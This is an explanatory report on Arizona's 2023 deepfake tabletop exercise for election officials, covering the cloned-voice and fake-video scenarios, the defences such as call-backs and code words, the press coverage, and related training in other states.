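# Arizona's deepfake training for election officials, December 2023

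## Why Arizona prepared for AI deception before the 2024 election

On 15 and 16 December 2023, election officials from across Arizona met at a hotel in Mesa, a suburb of Phoenix, to rehearse an election in which the people contacting them might not be who they seemed to be. The office of Arizona Secretary of State Adrian Fontes ran the exercise, and its organisers made deepfakes for it, including videos of Fontes. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, which software generates using recordings of that person.

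Few American election offices had trained for AI deception by the end of 2023. Arizona trained early at least as much because of its recent politics as because of the technology.

### Who runs Arizona's elections

Each of Arizona's 15 counties runs its own elections, and the Arizona Citizens Clean Elections Commission's *How Elections Work* describes how officials divide the work. The elected county recorder handles voter registration and early voting, including mailing out ballots and checking the signatures on returned ones. An elections director, appointed by the county's board of supervisors or the recorder, manages polling places, poll workers and vote counting. The supervisors set the budgets for both and certify the county's results. The secretary of state, Arizona's chief election officer, writes the procedures manual that counties must follow, maintains the statewide voter registration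 database, and adds up and certifies the statewide results.

The commission presents this decentralisation as a safeguard, since no single point of entry would let an intruder disrupt the whole election. It also gives an impersonator many people to target. County staff follow rules written by a distant state office, so a phone call or email that seems to come from that office carries some authority.

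Fontes, a lawyer and former Marine, had worked at both the county and state levels. He was recorder of Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix and most of the state's voters, from January 2017 until January 2021. He lost his bid for re-election in November 2020 to Stephen Richer, a Republican, by 4,599 votes. Two years later Fontes, a Democrat, was elected secretary of state with about 52% of the vote, beating Mark Finchem, a Republican state representative. He took office in January 2023, eleven months before the exercise. He won a second term in November 2026, as Hupka reported in *Democrat elected to oversee 2028 election in Arizona* (2026).

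### The 2020 result and its aftermath

Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 10,457 votes, or 0.3%. Donald Trump falsely blamed fraud for his defeat, and the Republican majority in the state Senate subpoenaed Maricopa County's election records. It gave them to Cyber Ninjas, a Florida firm that had never conducted an election recount. After six months, the firm's tally put Biden's lead 360 votes above the official margin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP review fails to produce any evidence that Arizona election was stolen* (2021). Fontes, by then out of office, told reporters that the people behind the review wanted "to scare people into doubting the system is actually working".

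The state attorney general's office investigated the wider set of allegations. Its memorandum, *Election Review Summary* (Grigsby, 2022), lists 638 complaints, 430 investigations and more than 10,000 hours of staff time. The office submitted 22 cases for prosecution, and no complainant gave it evidence of organised fraud. Finchem, who was about to run against Fontes, had said publicly that a source told him of more than 30,000 fictitious votes in Pima County. When agents interviewed him, he did not repeat this claim and said he had no evidence of fraud.

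One episode in the memorandum is directly relevant to officials' later fears about AI. Cyber Ninjas circulated a photograph and alleged that it showed two Maricopa County employees deleting data from an election server. The picture was a real image from the county's public live feed, but the employees were preparing the server so they could give its data to the state Senate, which had demanded it. A false caption on a real image was enough to start a lasting rumour. With an AI tool, a person wouldn't even need to find a suitable image. In October 2023, the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* described the risk that someone could alter authentic footage of election workers so that they appear to destroy ballots.

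The rumours led to threats against the people they named. Three days after Cyber Ninjas presented its findings, an Iowa man left a voicemail telling Clint Hickman, a member of Maricopa County's board of supervisors, "We're going to hang you", according to the Justice Department. By March 2024, federal prosecutors had brought seven cases against people living outside Arizona for threatening its election workers, the Sun Journal reported. One defendant, from Ohio, received 30 months in prison for voicemails to Katie Hobbs, Fontes's predecessor as secretary of state. Distrust persisted after the 2022 midterms, when only 36% of Republicans in the state said they believed officials had run that election fairly, according to CyberScoop's *Training days*.

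### What the turnover figures measure

Many election officials left. The state had lost 176 years of collective experience since November 2020, and median experience in the 12 affected counties had dropped from 10 years to about 1, according to *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2024), an article on the news site Arizona Mirror.

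These numbers come from *The High Cost of High Turnover*, which the advocacy group Issue One published in September 2023. Issue One counted only the two top jobs in each county, recorder and elections director, or about 30 posts. Its research director, Michael Beckel, told the Phoenix radio station KJZZ (2023) that the count did not reach "the staff level". The total experience lost across Arizona's election offices was therefore probably more than 176 years. But the 176 years do not account for the experience that the officials' successors brought. Issue One's press release gave the total as 168 years.

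The median is harder to interpret because it covers only counties where at least one of the two officials was new, which makes a large fall almost inevitable. New officials are also not always novices. Issue One noted in a later study, *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, that Virginia Ross had spent nearly ten years as recorder of Pinal County, which borders metropolitan Phoenix, before becoming its elections director.

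Even with those qualifications, turnover among Arizona's election officials was high. Richer became Maricopa's recorder in 2021, and by early 2024 he told NPR (2024) that he was already the fourth or fifth most senior of the state's 15 recorders. Threats do not explain every departure. In his written testimony to Congress, *Statement of Adrian Fontes*, Fontes (2024) also cited ordinary retirements, "the natural graying of our field". But there is little doubt that threats played a part in some cases. Lisa Marra, the elections director of Cochise County, resigned in early 2023 after her supervisors illegally asked her to release ballots for a hand count, and she called the working environment "physically and emotionally threatening". In Pinal, four elections directors left between January 2021 and June 2023. The county's supervisors then put the department under the recorder, Dana Lewis, who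 would later be among the participants in Mesa.

Such turnover also matters for impersonation, although Issue One was concerned with it for other reasons. An official in her first year knows less about how the secretary of state's staff talk, and what they would never ask for, than someone who has dealt with them for ten years.

### What AI could do by late 2023

Toshi Hoo directs the emerging media lab at the Institute for the Future, which made the deepfakes for the exercise. He said the last AI-generated video some of the officials remembered seeing was a 2018 deepfake of Barack Obama. *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024*, a Washington Post report that ran in the Anchorage Daily News, quotes Hoo recalling that the Obama video "took a week of computer scientists and a super computer". By the time of the exercise, he said, anybody with a web browser and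 a webcam could make a clone of themselves.

If Hoo meant the best-known Obama deepfake of that year, by the director Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed, he exaggerated how hard it was to make. Its makers used a free application called FakeApp and needed about 56 hours, according to ABC7 New York's *Director Jordan Peele uses Barack Obama to spread message about fake news*. That is still much more work than opening a web page, and Hoo was right that deepfakes had become easier to make.

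Voices had become especially easy to copy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that later helped design parts of the exercise, reported in October 2023 that a scammer could clone a voice convincingly from less than 30 seconds of audio. Election officials explain procedures and results in public as part of their job, so recordings of them are easy to find. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could write many fraudulent emails without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. WormGPT, a chatbot its sellers advertised for making malware and running email scams, cost about $70 a month. Many election offices had very little capacity to check anything, since nearly half of those in the United States have at most one full-time employee.

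Much of the threat from AI deception was still a forecast in 2023. That September, *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), joint advice from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reported only limited signs of significant use by state-sponsored attackers. The agencies worried that the tools were becoming available to less capable attackers. CISA gave state and local election offices risk assessments and security guidance, but later withdrew that support. By 2026, voice cloning had become a commodity and a lack of technical skill no longer held attackers back, according to the security company Arsen in *The Slovakia Election Deepfake*.

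Two incidents from 2023 gave the forecast some support. On 22 May an image of black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The Russian state broadcaster RT shared it, as did a fake Bloomberg News account with a blue check mark, which anyone could by then buy. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, and an investigator at the research group Bellingcat pointed out that the fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers, as Michigan Public reported in *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon were probably created by AI* (2023). Share prices dipped briefly. Snopes, the fact-checking site, cited a fall of 0.26% but said only that the image may have caused it.

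The second incident came two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, when a recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place, but tens of thousands of people heard the recording, according to Kőváry Sólymos (2023) in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. Slovak rules require media and politicians to stay silent for the 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording hard to rebut, and the policy on manipulated media at Facebook's owner, Meta, covered only video, as the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*.

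After Šimečka lost, commentators wondered whether this was the first election decided by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, think that explanation is too simple. Supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, were less willing to talk to pollsters, so Šimečka's apparent lead was doubtful, and Fico's sympathy for Russia already had a large audience. They add that only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote and that more than half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation. This is good reason to doubt that the clip changed the result. Arizona still had reason to worry, because a fake about election-rigging there would also have reached many people who already expected to hear that the election was rigged.

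### Fooling voters and fooling staff

Both incidents were attempts to deceive the public. An election office can respond to such a fake by publishing a correction and asking journalists and platforms for help, but it does not control where the fake spreads. Fontes said of private chatrooms and messaging apps, "There's a lot of spaces we just don't have control over."

The exercise dealt with such fakes too, but its main concern was deception aimed at the people who run elections. An attacker needs to fool only one employee into giving up a password or following a fake order. Russian military intelligence tried this without AI days before the 2016 election, when its hackers posed as an election equipment vendor and emailed malicious software to 122 local officials, according to the Brennan Center. The FBI later confirmed breaches in two county elections departments. A cloned voice on the phone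 makes the same trick more persuasive, but staff can protect themselves by agreeing in advance to hang up and call the real person back.

Habits like that take practice, so Fontes's office chose to run a tabletop exercise, or TTX. In a TTX, teams play their own or assigned roles and decide how to respond to a simulated crisis as the organisers give them updates. Police and the military commonly train this way. The format suits election offices because nobody can postpone election day to sort out who should call whom, and because the people who have to cooperate work for different employers. Fontes told Congress that police officers, who seldom deal with elections and want to avoid looking political, often struggle to know when to step in.

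Election threats are also hard to predict. Bill Ekblad, an election security official in Minnesota, told CyberScoop that Russian interference caught administrators off guard in 2016. Four years later they were ready for foreign operations but instead faced a wave of physical threats to election workers. Ekblad concluded that practising quick reactions is better than preparing for a single scenario. In joint advice, the NSA, FBI and CISA likewise told organisations to rehearse their responses to deepfakes. But in 2023 election officials had nothing specific to rehearse with. They told the Brennan Center that they did not have enough direction on how to handle AI threats. The centre and the Elections Group, a consultancy that works with election offices, helped Fontes's staff write the scenarios.

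## The two-day exercise in Mesa, December 2023

On 1 November 2023, six weeks before the exercise, Fontes told a US Senate committee about a deepfake scenario that was keeping him up at night. Someone working for a foreign government fakes a video of a secretary of state telling voters that a power outage has moved their polling place, and people drive around looking for it. The real official then goes on television to correct the story, and Fontes asked how anyone would know that this was the real one. He said his office's next tabletop exercise would include officials from all 15 counties, but his statement did not mention that a deepfake of him would appear in it.

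### Who took part

Fontes's office ran the exercise with the Brennan Center, the Elections Group and the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California. The fullest account comes from those three partners. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024), their scenario planner for election offices around the country, opens with a case study of the Mesa exercise.

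The county delegations included IT staff, police and emergency managers as well as election officials. The Arizona Secretary of State's press release, *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop Exercises*, lists the other participants and observers, who came from CISA, the FBI, the Justice Department, the state's counterterrorism centre and several congressional offices, among others. OpenAI and Microsoft sent people to talk about the technology. The organisers' slides, *Arizona Statewide Election Security TTX 2023* (2023), also name four members of the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving mailed ballots.

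Accounts of the attendance differ. Scripps News reported that Fontes convened more than 150 election workers. Harris and colleagues say that most participants sat in ten teams of eight to ten, or 80 to 100 people in all. Both figures could be right, because there were also three more tables of players, a facilitator for each county team, and the speakers and observers. But in that case many of the 150 were not election workers.

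The sources also disagree about how many counties took part. Buggle (2024), in *Arizona officials combat AI election misinformation with bills, security trainings*, wrote that all 15 had sent representatives, while Harris and colleagues count 14. The lower number is probably correct for Mesa, because the press release says only that the state offered the training to all 15, and Buggle was describing several training sessions together.

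Fontes's office called the event the first election tabletop exercise to include deepfakes, and "first-of-its-kind" became the usual description. The federal Election Assistance Commission used the same phrase in its 2023 notice of an award to the exercise for innovation, but it copied whole sentences of the notice from the state's press release, so the notice is not independent support for the claim.

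Most of the format came from earlier exercises. Arizona Agenda's *A shitstorm of an election* describes a one-day exercise in a north Phoenix hotel while Katie Hobbs was still secretary of state. Officials ran imaginary counties on limited budgets, and organisers confronted them with ransomware, false rumours and armed protesters. Hobbs's office had held a similar session in 2019. Ken Matta, the security chief who designed the Phoenix exercise, said that no combination of purchases would make the election go smoothly. He was also one of three people who explained the rules in Mesa. The AI fakes were new in December 2023, though the organisers are the only source for the claim that nobody had used them in an election exercise before.

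### The rules and the clock

The exercise took two half-days and included about three hours of play in total. The programme began at noon on Friday with talks on threats, state and federal help, and working with the police. Play ran from 2:15 to 3:50 that afternoon and from 10:30 to noon on Saturday. At the end of each day, participants discussed what they had learned.

Each of the ten teams had its own table and ran a fictitious county. Most people played a version of their real job. Separate tables represented the secretary of state's office, the companies that supply election equipment and services, and law enforcement and cybersecurity, so county teams could ask them for help. A facilitator at each county table delivered the news and wrote down what the team did, but never gave answers.

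Players received news as "injects". Some were videos, often imitating television reports, and others were audio clips imitating phone calls. Emails, articles and social media posts came on paper. People playing reporters and the elections director of "Lakers County" also approached players with questions. The slides included a warning to pay attention to every inject, even if it named another county.

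Each team also had $30,000 to spend on "fortifications", the organisers' term for security measures. These included anti-phishing training, backup phone and internet connections, and multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The price of each measure reflected staff time as well as money. The organisers deliberately made the budget too small to buy everything, and teams had to spend it before Election Day.

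If a team bought the anti-phishing training, the organisers removed the phishing scenario from its table. The team then never faced the AI-written emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office and were designed to collect county logins. But it might not be able to afford the backup communications as well, and would then have to improvise if a later inject cut off its phones. A team that bought the backup first would still have working phones but might have its passwords stolen through phishing.

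This rule made the choices matter, but it overstated how well training works. In a real office, a phishing course makes people less likely to click on a bad link, but it doesn't stop the emails. The rule also gave teams that paid for protection less practice at spotting that kind of fake.

On Friday, each 15 minutes of play represented a month, so the six months before the election of 5 November 2024 took 90 minutes and each day lasted 30 seconds. On Saturday, the teams played Election Day, with each hour lasting about four and a half minutes. A 90-minute session covered about 20 hours, enough for a full day of voting and some of the counting that night.

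At that speed, a three-minute call to confirm an order used up 40 minutes of the simulated Election Day, or six days of the simulated months before it. If a team in Mesa obeyed a fake instruction, it may have done so partly because it had so little time to check. The pressure was intentional, and participants were told in the slides to expect "some chaos" and to make decisions even with poor information. According to The Verge's *Election officials are role-playing AI threats to keep them from undermining democracy* (2024), Murphy Hebert, a deputy assistant secretary of state, said officials had even less time than the journalists who tried a version of the game in May 2024.

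### The fakes

The event opened with a deepfake video of Fontes telling the officials they were "on the front lines" and wishing them luck. Another deepfake closed the second day. In it, Fontes congratulated everyone and said he was off to relax on his back patio and watch his son play ice hockey on the frozen lake behind their house in Phoenix. The organisers had included that line as a clue, since lakes in Phoenix do not freeze.

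Most of the fakes aimed at election staff impersonated the secretary of state's office. In one voicemail, a cloned voice that seemed to belong to a member of Fontes's staff told counties to keep polling places open because of a court order that did not exist. Michael Moore, the office's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that another call used a cloned voice from the office to ask for the passwords to county voter registration databases.

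Both requests were unusual, and calling the person's known number would have exposed either one. Participants also heard AI-generated voters complain that their ballots had not arrived, according to the Washington Post's account in the Anchorage Daily News. These calls were harder to deal with because an election office cannot dismiss a complaint that might come from a real voter.

Other injects imitated attempts to deceive the public. A post that appeared to come from Fontes's X account showed a worried-looking Latino man. It warned that immigration officers would be near polling places on Election Day and might detain anyone who could not prove citizenship. A fake picture showed Moore planting a bomb at the company that prints the state's ballots. A fake video showed an official from a state election nonprofit throwing ballots in the garbage, similar to what the Brennan Center had warned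 of about two months earlier.

The organisers also played a video of Dana Lewis, the Pinal County recorder, speaking German and Chinese. It mainly demonstrated that someone could make an official appear to address voters in a language she does not speak. Her office might not understand the message well enough to correct it.

Most of this did not require AI. Liz Howard of the Brennan Center, who spoke in Mesa, later told California legislators that most of the scenarios in the centre's exercises could have happened without it. A person can write a phishing email or a false post by hand. In *Testimony of Liz Howard, Brennan Center for Justice* (2024), she argued that AI makes such attacks easier to launch and allows many more of them. She also said that fake audio was relatively good at the time, while fake video was harder to make and easier to spot. Moore said he feared cloned voices most.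 The voicemails were probably a more realistic threat in 2023 than the videos of Fontes, which got most of the attention.

Harris and colleagues say that all the AI tools in the exercise were free or cheap and needed no special technical skill. The Institute for the Future used material from Fontes's X account, and Moore described the result as a "repurposed video" with a cloned voice. Fontes and Lewis both agreed to be impersonated and cooperated, with Lewis recording a 30-second clip. She thought the voice was "spot on" but some of her facial features were exaggerated.

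Officials told the Washington Post that they had destroyed the deepfakes so that nobody could misuse them. Some of the other material seems to have survived, since Howard said the scenario planner includes many of the AI-generated items from the Brennan Center's exercises. But she was talking about several events, so this does not show that any of the Mesa videos were kept. The planner does reproduce a deepfake of Fontes, but in it he explains the dangers of AI.

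### When participants caught on

By most accounts, the fake welcome was convincing. Moore said many people "did not realize at first" that they were not watching the real Fontes. Reports differ on when they found out. Harris and colleagues write that participants mostly did not learn what was fake until the end of the second day, and the Washington Post reported that the real Fontes broke the news to a shocked audience at the end. But CyberScoop reported that the audience needed "serious prompting" to realise the video they had just seen was fake, which suggests that the organisers told them soon after it played.

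The agenda fits the later date better. It lists a session called "How AI Assisted the TTX" at 12:35 on Saturday, after play had finished, and closing remarks from Fontes at 1:15. Some people may have guessed or heard earlier, which could explain CyberScoop's version. The Post reported that the frozen lake revealed that the ice hockey video was fake, and that nobody was fooled this time. If the video played after the session on AI, though, the audience already knew to expect a fake.

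On Friday, before the game began, Noah Praetz, co-founder of the Elections Group, and Howard gave the participants a talk on threats, with slides on deepfakes and on voice cloning in scams. This general warning evidently did not make people suspicious of a particular message. Praetz noticed the same thing across exercises of this type. He said in Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI* that trainers had to slip in fake instructions a couple of times before people began to ask whether the voice was AI.

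Participants in Mesa became more suspicious. By the second day, Harris and colleagues write, many were asking callers for credentials. They had also set up group chats with the secretary of state's office and law enforcement to check whether messages were real. They learned to agree on code words and to call people back. One participant found the chaos "disorienting at first" but easier to handle on the second day.

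It is hard to know how much of this came from being fooled. Just before Saturday's game, the participants heard talks about sharing information between offices and reporting anything suspicious, and were told on one slide to send doubtful cases to Moore or his colleague. They had also had a night to think and a chance to compare notes over dinner. Still, the group chats were a sensible response, since a caller who can imitate one official's voice cannot easily get into a chat that the real officials have already set up.

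Some participants came away doubting much more than phone calls. "By the end of the second day, you're like: Trust no one", Lewis recalled. Constance Hargrove, the elections director of Pima County, which includes Tucson, said she and her colleagues "began to question everything". Fontes, however, told The Verge that the aim was for people to be "vigilant but not mistrustful". An election office cannot run by trusting no one, because its staff have to act on messages from the state all day. The group chats and call-backs are closer to Fontes's aim, since they give people a reason to trust messages that pass these checks.

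All of these are recollections or the organisers' own observations. In KTAR News' *Arizona training election employees, law enforcement on AI hoaxes, deep fakes* (2024), Fontes said the exercise tested whether people would "fall into the traps that were set", but he did not say how many did. The facilitators wrote down what each team did, and the agenda included a half-hour "After Action & Recap" session, so the organisers must have known at least some of the results. But neither Fontes's office nor its partners appear to have published an after-action report, a count of the teams that obeyed a fake order, or a later test of the same people. Fontes's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Election Security Advisory Committee* (2025) lists the exercise's purpose and the training that followed, but no results.

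Fontes said in May 2024 that people seeing the newest AI tools for the first time found them scary, while those who had attended the Mesa exercise saw "a logical progression" and could be more thoughtful about it. His impression is plausible, but he was judging his own programme.

### What two officials changed

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from Lewis and Hargrove, who told the Washington Post what they did when they got home. Lewis was already careful online and avoided posting on Twitter. After Mesa she unfriended people on Facebook, blurred other people's faces in her photos and cropped her own face so that it showed only "from the eyes up".

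This gives a stranger less material for a fake, but probably not much less. Lewis holds elected office and has to speak in public, and the Institute for the Future needed only a short recording to copy her voice convincingly. Her family photographs are easier to keep out of a fake than her own voice and likeness.

Hargrove told her staff to verify information before acting on it. If an email from her seemed out of character, she told them to "get out of your chair and walk to my office" and ask whether she had sent it. This has a better chance of working because nobody has to judge how realistic a fake looks or sounds. But it depends on someone noticing that the request is odd, and a careful attacker would ask for something ordinary. Walking over to ask also works only inside the building. If a message claimed to come from the secretary of state's office, more than 100 miles away in Phoenix,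 her staff would have to phone to check.

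## Press coverage and similar training in other states, 2024

Politico reported on the Mesa exercise in December 2023, the month it took place. Most national coverage came in spring 2024, after someone had used a cloned voice on real voters.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On the weekend before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a voice like President Biden's advised them not to vote that Tuesday. The state's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into a Texas company that allegedly placed the calls, according to the Washington Post's report in the Anchorage Daily News. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant who made the robocall $6 million, as Dwyer and Herndon reported in *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway* (2024).

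The calls seemed to come from the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a Democratic operative in the state. She told CyberScoop that quickly alerting state officials, police and the media did a lot to limit the effect on voting. She may be right, though it is hard to know how many people would otherwise have stayed at home.

Michael Moore, Fontes's security chief, called the voice "basically a perfect clone" but compared the scheme to robbing a convenience store with a laser rifle. He found the episode unnerving because the caller had used the tools badly, and he wondered what would happen when people used them more intelligently.

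The robocall gave reporters a real case to compare with Arizona's rehearsal. Stars and Stripes (2024) made the comparison in March, in a story that also covered Washington state's warning to voters and new bills from Oregon to Florida. The comparison is limited because the New Hampshire calls went to voters, while the cloned voices in Mesa asked election staff for passwords or a change in polling hours. The calls showed that a clone could pass for a famous person on the phone, but they were not evidence that anyone was trying this on election offices.

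The same story mentioned a problem that training can do little to solve. In late 2023, Donald Trump falsely claimed that the producers of an ad showing his real gaffes had used AI-generated content. This is an example of the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain when public awareness of fakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Publicity about deepfakes, including publicity for Arizona's exercise, may make such claims more believable.

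### What the coverage added

CyberScoop's main contribution was Moore's description of the fakes, and the Post's was its interviews with Dana Lewis and Constance Hargrove.

Other outlets mostly repeated what was already known. The Washington Examiner's *Arizona election officials trained to prepare for deepfakes ahead of election* (2024) repeated the account of the fake Fontes's welcome speech and reported that officials were practising how to tell deepfakes from real videos. It left out much of what happened in Mesa, where participants learned to call people back and agree on code words because they might not be able to tell the difference. Fontes told the radio programme Marketplace that generative AI was "not a new weapon", in an interview that appeared as Fronteras Desk's *How Arizona is preparing for AI-powered election misinformation*.

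In October, Dwyer and Herndon, writing for ABC News, mistakenly placed the first AI scenarios within the previous six months, although the Mesa training had taken place ten months earlier. Most of the detailed coverage relied on the same few organisers and participants, so the number of articles does not show how well the training worked.

The exercise also won a federal award. On 29 May 2024, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission announced its annual Clearinghouse Awards, or "Clearies", for work done in 2023 (*32 Programs from Election Offices Across the Country Recognized for Excellence in Election Administration*, 2024). Arizona's "AI TTX" won in the category "Outstanding Innovations in Election Cybersecurity and Technology". The other winner in the category was a stabilising bracket for electronic poll book equipment in Knox County, Indiana.

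One Election Assistance Commission page about Arizona's award uses the same category name, but another, with identical text about the exercise, uses "Innovation and New Tools in Election Security and Technology". The commission probably renamed the category a year later, since Pima County (2025) used the newer name when it announced an honourable mention in the 2024 awards. The name in the original announcement is therefore the right one for Arizona's award. The judges, who included current and former election officials, considered six criteria. Only one was positive results, and the commission's summary of Arizona's entry does not give any.

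### The session for journalists

On 9 May 2024, Fontes's office and its partners ran a version of the game in Mesa for reporters from Arizona newsrooms and national outlets including NPR and the New York Times.

This time the organisers labelled the deepfake. Scripps News reported that a large notice in the corner of the screen read "AI-generated for educational purposes only" and that the fake Fontes introduced itself as an impersonation. It then switched to German and French. In September, Fontes told Congress that an AI version of him had been almost impossible to detect until it spoke French and Chinese. That account doesn't match this session, so he was either describing a different one or misremembering.

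Before play began, Siddharth Hiregowdara of CivAI, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI in politics, demonstrated his tools on a reporter in the room, Hank Stephenson of the Arizona Agenda. He used Stephenson's public LinkedIn profile to produce a fake story of fraud and a picture of Stephenson in an orange jumpsuit. According to The Verge, the demonstration also included a personalised phishing email and a clone of Stephenson's voice made from a podcast.

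The reporters then ran five fictitious counties named after Arizona's "Five Cs": Cotton, Climate, Copper, Citrus and Cattle. Each county had $30,000 to spend on fortifications, which ranged from website firewalls to active shooter training and mental health care for staff. Most cost between $3,000 and $10,000, and the cheapest was $250, according to MacDonald-Evoy, who played for Citrus County.

In MacDonald-Evoy's account, the budget forced his team to argue. He wanted a firewall and winced when the team spent $3,000 on a crisis communication plan. When false information in Spanish later began spreading through a WhatsApp channel, he admitted he had been wrong to resist spending on crisis management. Two months before the simulated election, the team had no money left and decided to ask the county and the federal government for more, but Michele Forney, a former Pinal County elections director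 who was advising them, warned that it "takes a very long time".

Meanwhile the organisers kept introducing scripted problems. Hundreds of similar records requests arrived at once, a get-out-the-vote group's chatbot gave voters wrong answers, and a rumour spread that there was a ballot drop box at a strip club. On Election Day, a familiar voice told counties that a court had extended voting until 9pm. Hours later, in the early afternoon, an email said that the message was fake and told them to close the polls immediately and submit results as soon as possible, earlier than state law allowed. The sequence was well designed, because someone who has just learned of one fake may be too quick to trust whoever exposed it.

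The Citrus County players caught a cloned voice. They received an email asking for a username and password, then a follow-up voicemail that seemed to come from a deputy assistant secretary of state. They thought the email looked suspicious and the voice sounded off, so they decided to call her. But they had just watched two experts demonstrate deepfakes, and they had a former elections director and a federal cybersecurity adviser at their table, so their success is a poor guide to how an unwarned county office would do.

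Fontes told Scripps News that his office had not imagined training reporters a year earlier, but had realised that "talking to the public really involves the press a lot". He wanted journalists to already know how Arizona runs its elections in case something went wrong in November. That makes sense, since a reporter who knows the normal procedure is more likely to spot a false announcement. He also told MacDonald-Evoy that the media and officials should not let AI "dominate the narrative". The request was awkward because the event opened with a deepfake and was bound to produce stories about AI.

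### Later exercises in Arizona

After the December exercise, the Arizona Secretary of State announced plans for two more in 2024. The office appears to have held more than that. Fontes told Congress in September 2024 that it had organised six exercises in different regions of the state, a separate series for law enforcement and the one for the media, and that all of them included AI fakes. He gave no dates and did not make clear whether Mesa was one of the six, so it is impossible to tell which, if any, were the two originally planned.

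Dwyer and Herndon lend his account some support. They refer to a series of Arizona exercises and quote one participant, Gina Roberts of the Citizens Clean Elections Commission. In one scenario, a fake news headline reported shootings at polling places and claimed that officials had moved the vote to 6 November. Their photographs, however, show a hotel ballroom in May 2024, possibly during the session for journalists.

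### The scenario planner

Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told the Post that there was "no way" the organisers could work with all 50 states before November, so he and his colleagues wrote the scenario planner for officials they could not train in person. The centre and its partners published it on 8 May, the day before the reporters played. In the Brennan Center for Justice's *Experts Create AI Scenario Planner to Prepare Election Officials for 2024 Elections* (2024), Norden said the planner showed that officials already had much of the knowledge and technology they needed.

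Harris and colleagues divide the threats into three methods of attack and illustrate them with nine hypothetical scenarios. For most of the scenarios, they also describe a similar event that had already happened.

| Method | Scenario | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the public | A deepfake of an election official gives false voting instructions | A 2022 video in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell troops to surrender |
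| Misleading the public | A WhatsApp group shares wrong drop box locations | No specific case |
| Misleading the public | A fake post warns of immigration officers at polling places | Fake images of officers arresting voters in 2016 |
| Misleading the public | A copy of a county website shows false results | A company that ran hundreds of imitation government sites, sued in 2020 |
| Misleading election workers | Emails or texts ask staff for login details | Russian emails to more than 100 election officials in 2016 |
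| Misleading election workers | A cloned voice extends polling hours | Alleged Russian and Chinese deepfakes in Slovakia and Taiwan |
| Harassing election workers | AI-generated calls jam an office's phones | Hundreds of calls to New Hampshire's secretary of state in 2023 |
| Harassing election workers | Posts call for armed protests at polling places | More than 60 protests that Russia organised through Facebook in 2016 |
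| Harassing election workers | AI-written records requests flood an office | Identical requests that activists sent to many offices in 2022 and 2023 |

The planner's seven preparatory steps are mostly ordinary good practice. Officials should:

- learn what AI can do
- take control of their websites and social media accounts
- plan how to communicate quickly
- tighten cyber and physical security
- get to know local reporters and other partners
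- decide whom to alert in an emergency
- line up legal help

The advice includes making sure an office can post a message on its website and all its social media accounts in under 30 minutes, and having colleagues share code words in person.

In the cloned-voice scenario, which Harris and colleagues adapted from Mesa, election workers get a voicemail in which an official seems to say that a court has ordered polls to stay open for an extra hour. Well before Election Day, the office should have given staff and polling place captains a number to call about any unusual or urgent request. It should also have set up a second channel for checking messages, written down whom to contact at the state election office, met local reporters and asked its attorney whether state law forbids impersonating an official.

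When the voicemail arrives, a worker who calls the number learns that there is no such order. The office then saves the recording and its details and contacts its attorney, the FBI, CISA and the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a national body that election offices use to share warnings. Finally, it publishes a statement confirming the real voting hours.

The phone number matters most here because calling back works however good the fake is. It is also useful when the message is genuine, since judges do sometimes extend voting hours and a worker who ignored a real order would turn voters away. The planner's tips for spotting fake videos are less dependable. Harris and colleagues suggest looking for lips out of step with the words, misplaced shadows and unnaturally smooth skin, but they also warn that the technology keeps improving and that no detection tool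 is perfect.

They conclude that most of the threats are not entirely new, but that AI lets attackers carry them out more convincingly, on a larger scale and at little cost. The earlier cases in the planner mostly support this. In 2023, for example, people flooded New Hampshire's phone lines without AI after the talk show host Charlie Kirk urged them to.

But a large enough increase in scale can also make an old defence ineffective. When activists sent the same records request to many offices, state offices and associations could help those offices coordinate a uniform response. With AI, each request can be worded differently and need its own answer. The cloned voicemail fits the conclusion least well, because people have long impersonated officials by email, but few could have imitated a particular colleague's voice on the phone.

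The planner is demanding for small offices. The Brennan Center for Justice acknowledged this in *How Election Officials Can Mitigate AI Threats to the 2024 Election* (2024), a two-page checklist of the steps most achievable by November, including multifactor authentication, code words and an up-to-date contact list.

### Training in other states

In January 2024, a month after the Mesa training, the Minnesota secretary of state's office brought together federal agencies and representatives of 50 of the state's 87 counties for a half-day session, CyberScoop reported. Participants watched short videos and discussed deepfakes as part of broader training on disinformation, cybersecurity and physical threats.

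This reached more counties than Arizona has, in much less time. But it probably gave people less practice at catching a fake while they were busy with something else, which was the hard part in Mesa. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, described deepfakes as "just a new method of expanding the challenge" and did not think AI required entirely new defences.

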